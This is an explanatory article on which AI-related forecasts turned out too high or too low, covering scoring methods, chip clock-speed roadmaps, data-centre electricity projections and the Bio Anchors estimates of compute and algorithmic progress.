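# Which AI-related quantities experts forecast too high or too low

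## How forecasts are scored, and who made them

For decades, engineers, researchers and professional forecasters have made numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies, such as how fast chips will run, how well AI systems will score on tests, when a machine will win a mathematical prize, and how much money AI companies will earn. Many of these forecasts have now come due. Some quantities exceeded the forecasts and others fell short. The direction of the error may depend on the kind of quantity, or on who made the forecast, when they made it, and how far ahead they were looking.

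In one survey, the median (middle) forecast was too high for a benchmark score and too low for AI companies' revenue. Around December 2024, several hundred people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of real software problems. They also forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecasts were 88% and $16 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes as 80.9% and $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had made both errors, with benchmark forecasts that were somewhat too high and a revenue forecast that was much too low.

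### Measuring a miss

An over-forecast is a forecast that was too high, or too early if it was for a date, and an under-forecast is one that was too low or too late. Over-forecasting a quantity doesn't always mean over-forecasting progress. If data centres use less electricity than engineers expected, the engineers over-forecast electricity use, possibly because chips became efficient faster than anyone thought.

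Forecasting too low a cost also means expecting too much of the technology. In a 2022 tournament, experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the actual price was $7.50. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) had to reverse every question on which a lower number meant faster progress before he could look for optimism and pessimism in a set of AI forecasts.

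A forecast's error can be measured in plain units, in logarithms or in time. Suppose forecasters expect a translation service to have 40 million subscribers by the end of 2021, but it has only 20 million by then and reaches 40 million at the end of 2023. The signed error in plain units is the forecast minus the outcome, or +20 million subscribers, where the plus sign marks an over-forecast. In logarithms, the error is the log of the forecast divided by the outcome. In base 2, log(40/20) = +1, which means the forecast was one doubling too high. The date error is 24 months, because the service reached 40 million two years later than forecast.

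Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how fast the quantity grows. For a service that doubles every three months, an error of one doubling is a delay of only three months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* uses a measure related to date error, the actual pace of events divided by the forecast pace. The translation service took four years to grow as much as forecasters expected in two, so its pace was 0.5.

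The choice of scale can decide whether a group of forecasters seems biased. Suppose a second forecaster had expected the service to stay at 10 million. In plain units, the two errors are +20 million and −10 million, which average to an over-forecast of 5 million. In base-2 logarithms, they are +1 and −1, which average to zero. The logarithm is the fairer measure for quantities that grow by multiples, such as revenue or computing power, because it gives a forecast of twice the true figure the same weight as a forecast of half.

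Percentage points understate changes near 0 and 100. A rise from 50% to 60% on a test removes a fifth of the remaining mistakes, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), reflect this difference, increasing by 0.41 in the first case and 2.50 in the second.

In the December 2024 survey, which of two forecasts missed by more depends on whether the error is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. That is a miss of 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 points for the coding benchmark. In log-odds, the miss was larger for public concern (1.18) than for the benchmark (0.55).

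Log-odds are a sensible default for such scores, but other scales are defensible. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six AI systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gain on the old exam went with an almost equal gain on the new one (a slope of 0.98). The slope was 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. Whether progress appears to have sped up between two tests can therefore depend on the scale. Another problem is that faulty questions can put a benchmark's real ceiling below 100%.

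When forecasters predict the year in which something will happen, the question is settled immediately if the event comes early but stays open for years if it comes late. The first questions to be settled will therefore mostly be those where the event came sooner than forecast, and counting too soon will overstate how often forecasters expected events too late. If the forecast date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the time since that date is only a minimum estimate of the error.

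For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often receive a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Because the gap is squared, the score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. It also depends on how hard the questions were. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 40% events happen 40% of the time, scores worse than 0.207 on average on events with a true probability between 30% and 70%.

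### When an error is systematic

Forecasters usually give a range as well as a number. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, one outcome in five should fall outside them, and half of all outcomes should land above the median. A single outcome that misses the median but falls well inside the range is therefore not evidence of bias. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, registered forecasts for two benchmarks in July 2022 and checked them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, slightly below and slightly above his medians, so they show no sign of bias.

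Across many outcomes, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the forecasts lean neither way, and bunch at one end if they lean high or low. Prieto tested this on a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, after 69 of its 111 questions had been resolved, meaning settled by a stated rule once the outcome was known. The percentiles showed no bias overall because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also leaned slightly high on economic indicators, but within the range of chance.

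An error is systematic when forecasters repeat it in the same direction over many resolved questions, and the errors do not all come from one surprise. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If ten errors are independent and each is as likely to be high as low, all ten will fall on the same side about once in 512 tries, so ten errors on the same side would be good evidence of bias. But if one unexpected invention moved all ten outcomes, the ten errors provide only as much evidence as one.

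AI forecasts are often linked in this way. While the 2024 survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much stronger results in mathematics and programming. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) found that later respondents generally gave higher forecasts, and that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated. Many measurements also share a source. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one programme, run by the evaluation group METR.

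Having many respondents does not solve this. Of the survey's respondents who gave 80% ranges, 87.0% gave one that contained the coding benchmark's outcome, but only 57.7% gave one that contained the revenue outcome. The revenue miss was plainly more serious, but 111 ranges for one number still test forecasts on only one event. Forecasters most need more settled questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of such questions among the field's main weaknesses.

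### Two baselines

A forecast can be wrong and still be useful if it comes closer than a rule that needs no expertise. Two such rules are the "no change" baseline, which repeats the latest value, and the "continue the trend" baseline, which extends recent growth. For the translation service, no change gives 10 million subscribers at the end of 2021. If the service had doubled from 5 to 10 million over the previous two years, the trend gives 20 million if it doubles again, which is exactly right, or 15 million if it adds another 5 million. Both trend figures are closer than the forecasters' 40 million, which shows that the forecasters wrongly expected growth to speed up.

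The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that, on the questions settled so far from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either the "no change" rule or the trend rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend. The institute attributes these results partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that move slowly. "No change" would be much easier to beat on a quantity that doubles every year.

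Both rules also need a correct starting value. The 2024 survey gave its respondents 35% as the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Binksmith and colleagues later noted that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

### The five main forecasting exercises

Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest that opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks measured mathematical ability, academic knowledge, video recognition and image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading pictures. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes over the four years, or about $80 per forecaster. The site limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which may partly explain why some results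 fell outside the forecast ranges.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) followed, running from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, along with many nearer events. Some were superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics, and others were domain experts, chosen for their professional knowledge of a subject. Participants first answered alone, then debated with others of their own type, and then debated again after the organisers merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled,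 and the next large group is due to settle in 2030.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed a different population, people who publish AI research. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all with recent papers at leading venues. The respondents' expertise is in building AI systems rather than forecasting, and nobody pays them for accuracy.

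The surveys ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Half the respondents are given a year and estimate the probability, while the other half are given a probability and estimate the year. This difference in wording has a large effect. In 2023, the group given years forecast a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 34 years, while the group given probabilities forecast the same chance within 17 years. The form of the question alone could therefore produce a date error of a few years in these surveys.

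The opening example comes from the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran with the AI Futures Project. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media, a newsletter and the organisers' own contacts. It had five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's ratings of dangerous capabilities, one on revenue and one on public concern. All questions were optional, and the only reward for good forecasts was a possible place on a leaderboard.

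Nearly three quarters of these respondents claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not typical of experts. Because so many of them expected rapid progress, an under-forecast from the group is more surprising than an over-forecast. The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of that year.

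The newest exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. Each month the institute puts new questions to more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and collects their reasons along with their numbers. It published the fifth round in February 2026. Most of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, so LEAP is more useful for learning what experts expect now than for measuring how often they are right. The average expert's 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is a forecast of the share of panel members who will pick that scenario as the closest match to the world, not the probability that the scenario comes true.

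## Processor clock speeds and data-centre electricity

In 2001 the semiconductor industry's engineers forecast that the fastest processors would run at 28.8 gigahertz (GHz, billions of clock cycles per second) by 2016. The fastest on sale in 2016 ran at about 5 GHz. Most forecasts of computers' electricity use have also been too high, though one of these was less inaccurate than it appears. A more recent forecast was too low.

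### The chip industry's roadmap

The clock-speed forecast comes from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, a set of tables with forecasts for the next 15 years. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States sponsored it. The 2001 edition had 839 experts working on it as volunteers. A little over half came from chip makers, and most of the rest came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. Few groups could have been better informed. They rewrote the roadmap in odd-numbered years and corrected its tables in even-numbered ones.

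A central committee first drew up summary tables of the main quantities, and specialist groups then wrote chapters to fit them, with several rounds of revision. The committee based its figures partly on the commercial aim of keeping up the industry's historical rate of improvement. It described this as a "top-down business incentive" to balance the specialists' tendency to become conservative. The main protection against optimism was a colour code, in which a red cell marked a value that nobody yet knew how to achieve in manufacturing.

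A processor's clock sets how fast it carries out its steps. The table below compares the roadmap's clock speeds, in GHz, with those of chips on sale. The Intel figures are normal speeds, excluding short bursts, for its fast new desktop chips. The IBM figures are for its fastest server and mainframe chips, which are the fairer comparison because the roadmap was about the most advanced chips.

| | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
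|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| 2005 edition | – | 15 | – | – |
| 2007 edition | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| 2011 edition | – | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Intel desktop chips | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| IBM server chips | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The 2001 roadmap's clock-speed forecast was good for its first three years, if anything slightly low. It predicted 2.3 GHz for 2002 and 4.0 GHz for 2004, while Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.06 GHz in late 2002 and 3.8 GHz in late 2004. In 2003 the forecast would have looked too low. Then Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4, and clock speeds almost stopped rising. By 2016 the forecast was 2.5 doublings too high compared with IBM's chips and 2.8 doublings too high compared with Intel's.

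The 2005 ITRS edition, the first full revision after the stall shown in the table, made the error worse. Asanović, Bodik, Demmel and colleagues (2009) noted in *A View of the Parallel Computing Landscape* that it had clocks passing 10 GHz in 2008 and reaching 15 GHz in 2010, higher than the 2001 edition's figure for 2010. A chart in the 2011 edition shows that the assumed growth rate fell from 18% a year in the 2005 edition to 8% in the 2007 edition and 4% in the 2011 edition. The working groups kept 4% in 2013. Each time they cut the rate, they also lowered the starting point, first to 4.7 GHz for 2007 and then to 3.6 GHz for 2010.

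In 2001 the experts expected clock speeds to reach 6.74 GHz in 2007. In 2011 they expected that speed in 2026, nineteen years later than in the 2001 forecast. The last set of cuts seems to have been about right. The 2011 edition forecast 6.2 GHz for 2024, and that year Intel sold a desktop chip, the Core i9-14900KS, that could reach 6.2 GHz, though only in short bursts and on its best cores. The trend that edition replaced would have given 16.6 GHz for 2024.

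### Why clocks stalled while transistor counts rose

Through the 1990s, clock speed roughly doubled with each generation of chips. Smaller transistors, which switch faster, increased clock speed by a factor of about 1.4. Pipelining added another factor of 1.4 by splitting each operation into shorter stages so that the clock could tick more often.

Engineers could foresee a limit to pipelining. The 2011 ITRS chapter on system drivers measures the length of a pipeline stage in delays of one basic switching circuit. Designers cut a stage from 32 delays to about 25 in a single generation. But the circuit that holds each stage's result takes up two or three delays, and a clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight, so each further cut gains less. The ITRS eventually fixed the figure at 12 and assumed that any later gains would have to come from faster transistors.

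Heat then limited how fast transistors could run. The power a chip uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is the electrical capacitance of its circuits, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value. If voltage falls by the same proportion and frequency rises by a factor of 1.4, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off about the same heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out this rule in 1974, and while it held, manufacturers could add transistors and raise clock speeds without making chips hotter.

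If the voltage can't fall, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1.4 times its previous power, or about the same amount, and a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. The industry had been departing from the rule even before the stall. Voltage had fallen only to about 0.85 times its previous level with each generation while frequency doubled, which by the same arithmetic also doubles the heat from a given area.

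Voltage stopped falling mainly because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistor therefore means lowering the threshold too. But a lower threshold lets more current through when the transistor should be off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Current also leaked through the insulating layers, which had become only a few atoms thick. According to the 2013 ITRS, voltage scaling ended when chip dimensions approached the molecular scale in the early 2000s.

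The clock-speed forecast in the 2001 tables depended on forecasts of voltage and power that also proved wrong. The tables projected that the supply voltage of high-performance chips would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. They also projected that manufacturers would let chips give off up to 190 watts of heat in 2007 and 288 watts in 2016. Manufacturers instead settled at around 120 watts, because cooling and packaging hotter chips cost too much.

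Engineers could still make transistors smaller, so the number on a chip kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors for memory and more processor cores. Two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the work of one with a quarter of the switching power, if the voltage can go that low and the software can divide the work. Software that divides easily, including AI training, kept getting faster while clock speeds stayed flat. By 2011 the working groups expected transistors' own switching speed to grow by 13% a year and clock speed by only 4%, because running chips as fast as the transistors allowed would have produced too much heat.

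### The record on density and timing

The 2001 roadmap was much more accurate on the number of transistors per chip. It forecast that a mainstream processor of 140 square millimetres would have 386 million transistors in 2007 and 3.1 billion in 2016. Intel's Penryn design, which went on sale in late 2007, had 410 million, and Apple's A10 phone processor of 2016 had 3.3 billion, both on smaller chips. For high-performance chips, the roadmap forecast 8.8 billion transistors in 2016. Intel's largest server processor that year had 7.2 billion, on a bigger chip than the roadmap allowed. That forecast was off by 0.3 doublings, compared with 2.5 doublings for the roadmap's clock speed forecast over the same 15 years.

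The experts forecast some advances in chipmaking too late and others too early. The 1994 edition of the American roadmap that preceded ITRS assumed that dimensions would shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but the industry took two. In 2001 the experts again assumed three. For memory chips they forecast a half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) of 32 nanometres in 2013, and manufacturers reached 28. For processors they forecast 45 nanometres in 2010 and 32 in 2013, but manufacturers reached 40 in 2010 and were still at 40 in 2013. FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel that reduces leakage, went into production in 2011, four years earlier than the roadmap forecast.

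New factory equipment arrived later than the experts forecast, or not at all. In 2011 they expected manufacturers to start using extreme ultraviolet light to print memory chips in 2013 and processors in 2015. Samsung began using it for processors in 2018 and for memory chips around 2020. The experts also expected mass production on silicon wafers 450 millimetres across by 2015 or 2016, but the industry abandoned that plan. Density still rose because manufacturers had other ways to print small features, such as exposing the same layer several times with the older light source. They had no comparable way to raise the clock speed of a 120-watt chip.

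### Were the figures targets or predictions?

One could reply that the roadmap was never meant as a forecast. The 2001 edition says it was compiled "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on its historical trends. It warns that treating every number as certain to come true would be a serious mistake. The 2011 and 2013 editions describe the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. On this view, a missed target means that research failed to solve a problem, not that the target was a mistake.

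The reply is partly right, but the tables were also meant as forecasts. The 2001 foreword says the document "predicts the main trends" of the industry, and the tables as a whole give "current best estimates" of when technologies would arrive. According to the text introducing the clock table, the working groups supplied its figures to forecast maximum frequencies. In 2013 the committee accepted that, where manufacturers already had a solution or an acceptable workaround, people could reasonably use the targets as guidelines for forecasting.

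The transistor-count forecasts are stronger evidence that aiming high isn't enough to explain the miss on clock speed. The same committee set them as targets too, for the same commercial reasons, and they were close to the actual counts. If aiming high were enough, they should have missed by a similar amount. The committee also acknowledged that the roadmap had been to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies measured themselves against it and tried to reach its targets early. That effort should have helped clock speeds as much as density, but it couldn't overcome the limit that voltage placed on clock speeds.

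The roadmap still seems to deserve less weight than a survey in which people state what they expect. Its tables contain no probabilities or ranges, so nobody can check whether the forecasters were overconfident. The clock-speed figures for 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016 were also all wrong for the same reason, so they are closer to one wrong forecast than to four.

### Half the grid by 2009

Peter Huber and Mark Mills made the best-known forecast of computers' electricity use in *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, a *Forbes* article from May 1999. They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips, including their manufacture, used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade.

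Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the starting figure and found it far too high. Office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or about 3% with telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing included. Much of the gap came from Huber and Mills's assumption that a personal computer and its accessories used about 1,000 watts. They based this on the maximum ratings printed on the equipment, which are several times what the machines draw in use.

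Koomey's *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011) estimated that American data centres used between 1.7% and 2.2% of the country's electricity in 2010. The *Forbes* forecast also covered computers in homes and offices, so this figure isn't a fair test of it. Van Heddeghem and colleagues' *Trends in Worldwide ICT Electricity Consumption from 2007 to 2012* (2014) is closer in scope, though it covers the whole world. It estimated that data centres, personal computers and communication networks together used 4.6% of electricity in 2012. The forecast of half was therefore roughly ten times too high.

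The incorrect starting value explains much of the overestimate, but not all of it. Growth from 13% to 50% in ten years multiplies the share by 3.8. The same growth from a correct starting value of 3% would have given about 12%, still more than double the later estimate.

### The EPA's projection for 2011

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started from much better data. In a 2007 report to Congress on servers and data centres, it estimated that American data centres used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2006. It projected that they would use about 107 TWh in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current pace, or about 125 TWh if efficiency improved only as slowly as it had in earlier years.

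Data centres used about 68 TWh, based on a 2016 report by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory, which estimated 70 TWh for 2014 and growth of only 4% over the previous four years. That report and the EPA's cover nearly the same equipment, so the comparison is reasonable. The EPA's forecast of 107 TWh was too high by about 0.65 doublings.

The agency had also estimated that better operation of existing equipment would cut the 107 TWh by about a fifth, to 86, and that wide use of the best available practices would cut it by up to 45%, to 59. Actual use fell between these two figures. Koomey concluded that it was below 107 TWh mainly because there were fewer servers than the EPA had expected, and less because of the efficiency measures in its report. The 2008 recession reduced server purchases, and companies adopted virtualisation, which lets one physical server run the programs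 of several. A nearly idle server can still draw around half of its full power, so replacing several of them with one busy server saves a lot of electricity.

Forecasters were unlucky with the recession, but the gain in efficiency lasted much longer. Masanet, Shehabi, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that the computing work done in the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. The electricity needed for a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 20% a year. It fell because chips did more work per unit of energy, virtualisation spread, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud centres. Cooling and other overheads could double a small server room's electricity use, but added only about a tenth in the best large centres.

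Forecasters who relied on this flat trend made the opposite error. In their 2016 report, Shehabi and colleagues projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. The laboratory's next report, in 2024, estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and that they used 176 TWh in 2023, as companies installed large numbers of AI servers that draw a lot of power. It also lowered the 2014 figure from 70 TWh to 58 TWh. Nobody meters every data centre, so the outcomes are themselves estimates based on equipment sales and typical power use, and an apparent forecast error of 10% or 20% may come from those estimates.

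### The International Energy Agency's range for 2026

*Electricity 2024*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in January 2024, projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh worldwide in 2026, with a central case of just over 800 TWh. The agency's later figures are 415 TWh for 2024 and, as Enlit World reported in April 2026, about 485 TWh for 2025. On a quick comparison, even the bottom of the projected range looks too high.

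Most of that gap arises because the later figures exclude cryptocurrency, which the IEA had expected to use about 160 TWh in 2026. Subtracting 160 TWh from each of the IEA's scenarios gives a range of roughly 460 to 890 TWh and a central case of about 640. Data centres had already passed the bottom of that range in 2025. If their use grows by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 TWh, which is well inside the range, and the central case will have been too high by less than a fifth of a doubling. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but so far this is a mild over-forecast at most, and much smaller than the *Forbes* one.

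Engineers forecast clock speeds too high because they extended a trend past a physical limit, the voltage below which transistors leak too much. The *Forbes* and EPA electricity forecasts were too high because analysts extended a trend that gains in efficiency then offset. Transistor counts rose about as expected and demand for computing rose enormously, but forecasters misjudged how much more transistors would raise clock speeds and how much more computing would raise electricity use. The 2016 projection for American data centres was too low because analysts expected the electricity used per unit of computing to keep falling as it had before.

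## Computing power and algorithms in the Bio Anchors model

The 2001 chip roadmap forecast clock speed and transistor counts separately, so readers could later see which trend had failed. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, can be checked the same way. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies would be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was 2050. She based it on separate forecasts of how much companies would spend on training AI, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how fast better methods would reduce the amount needed. Her forecasts of spending and prices were close, but she put algorithmic progress, the gain from better methods, at about 30% a year, and researchers later measured it at about 200%.

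### How the model works

Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP a transformative system would need if developers trained it with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she took a range of guesses from biology. They came from the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, the information in the human genome, and all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She made three versions of the first guess, because a system that must learn to plan over years needs more training than one that only has to react within seconds. She then gave each guess a weight and combined them into one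 probability distribution. To reach the middle of it from GPT-3, developers would have to cross about twelve powers of ten, according to Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

The other half of the model is the effective compute that developers can afford in a given year:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

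For 2025, Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total before any algorithmic gain. After that, she expected spending to double roughly every two years until 2040 and eventually grow only as fast as the largest national economy, capped at 1% of that economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years.

The probability that developers can afford a transformative system in a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's effective compute. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts this probability at about 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100.

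### Forecast and measured growth

Tom Davidson, another AI forecasting researcher, published an extended version of the model in 2023. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI, and Alexander used that comparison to score Cotra's inputs too. The growth rates in the table are yearly multiples, so 1.3 means 30% growth per year.

| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $0.5 billion |
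| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | about 1.35 |
| Growth in physical computation per training run | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Growth in effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The spending forecast was bold for its time, since GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million and xAI's Grok 4 about $490 million, both released in 2025. Cotra's forecast was therefore about twice too high, but spending had grown roughly a hundredfold since GPT-3.

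Cotra's growth rate for FLOP per dollar was about right, though measurements of it range from roughly 26% to 60% a year depending on the chips and years chosen. Her starting value was less accurate, and in 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She had based the original on a chip that was about to be replaced by one that was two to three times better value. She had also used rental prices, although big companies pay two to three times less, and had assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's capacity, when by 2022 they were using about half.

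Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. On that estimate, Cotra's original figure for FLOP per dollar was 1.3 doublings too low, and her revised figure was 1.9 doublings too high. Her original errors on spending and FLOP per dollar nearly cancelled, so her forecast for the largest training run in 2025 was 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁶.

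Physical computation still grew somewhat faster than the forecast factor of 2.8 a year (3.6 for effective compute divided by 1.3 for algorithms), partly because companies ran their chips for longer on each training run, which neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for. But algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the yearly gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale.

By coincidence, 3.6 appears in the table as both the forecast growth of effective compute, which includes algorithms, and the measured growth of physical computation alone. Bigger training runs therefore provided as much growth as Cotra and Davidson had expected from computation and algorithms together.

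### What the error does over five years

Effective compute that grows 3.6-fold a year increases about 600-fold in five years. At 10.7-fold a year, it increases about 140,000-fold, about 230 times as much as at the slower rate.

The error in dates is much smaller. At the measured rate, effective compute grows 600-fold in about 2.7 years (ln 600 / ln 10.7), so developers reached the level expected at five years 2.3 years early. The gap widens over longer periods. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies because in her model growth slows as spending approaches its ceiling.

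Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for general AI once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the change by cutting the assumed computation needed by almost four orders of magnitude. That cut was based on a rough judgement of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

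### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six systems, the required computation halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

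Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative system. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, equivalent to gains of 41% down to 22% a year, and used the slower rates for guesses that left less room for improvement.

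Both steps made the forecast too low. On a log scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the study's rate accounts for the rest. Alexander attributes the larger part to the study's choice of target. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less computing power, but they still had many such savings to find at the frontier. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

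The only other systematic study of algorithmic progress Cotra knew of, by Katja Grace in 2013, mostly covered problems outside machine learning and was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra also warned readers that she had spent less time on this topic than on any other main part of the model.

A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, picked up on that warning and objected that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also criticised the model for using single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Using ranges would have spread the model's probabilities more widely and given early dates more weight.

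### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The 200% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the computation needed to develop a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. It places AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which allows comparisons between systems that never took the same tests. If the sixfold estimate is right and physical computation grew 3.6 times a year, effective compute grew almost 22 times a year. Developers would then have reached Cotra's five-year level in about 2.1 years.

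Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same ability. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its average error at this stage is the pretraining loss. They then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests. Researchers would therefore find much more progress between those versions if they measured it by capability tests than by pretraining loss.

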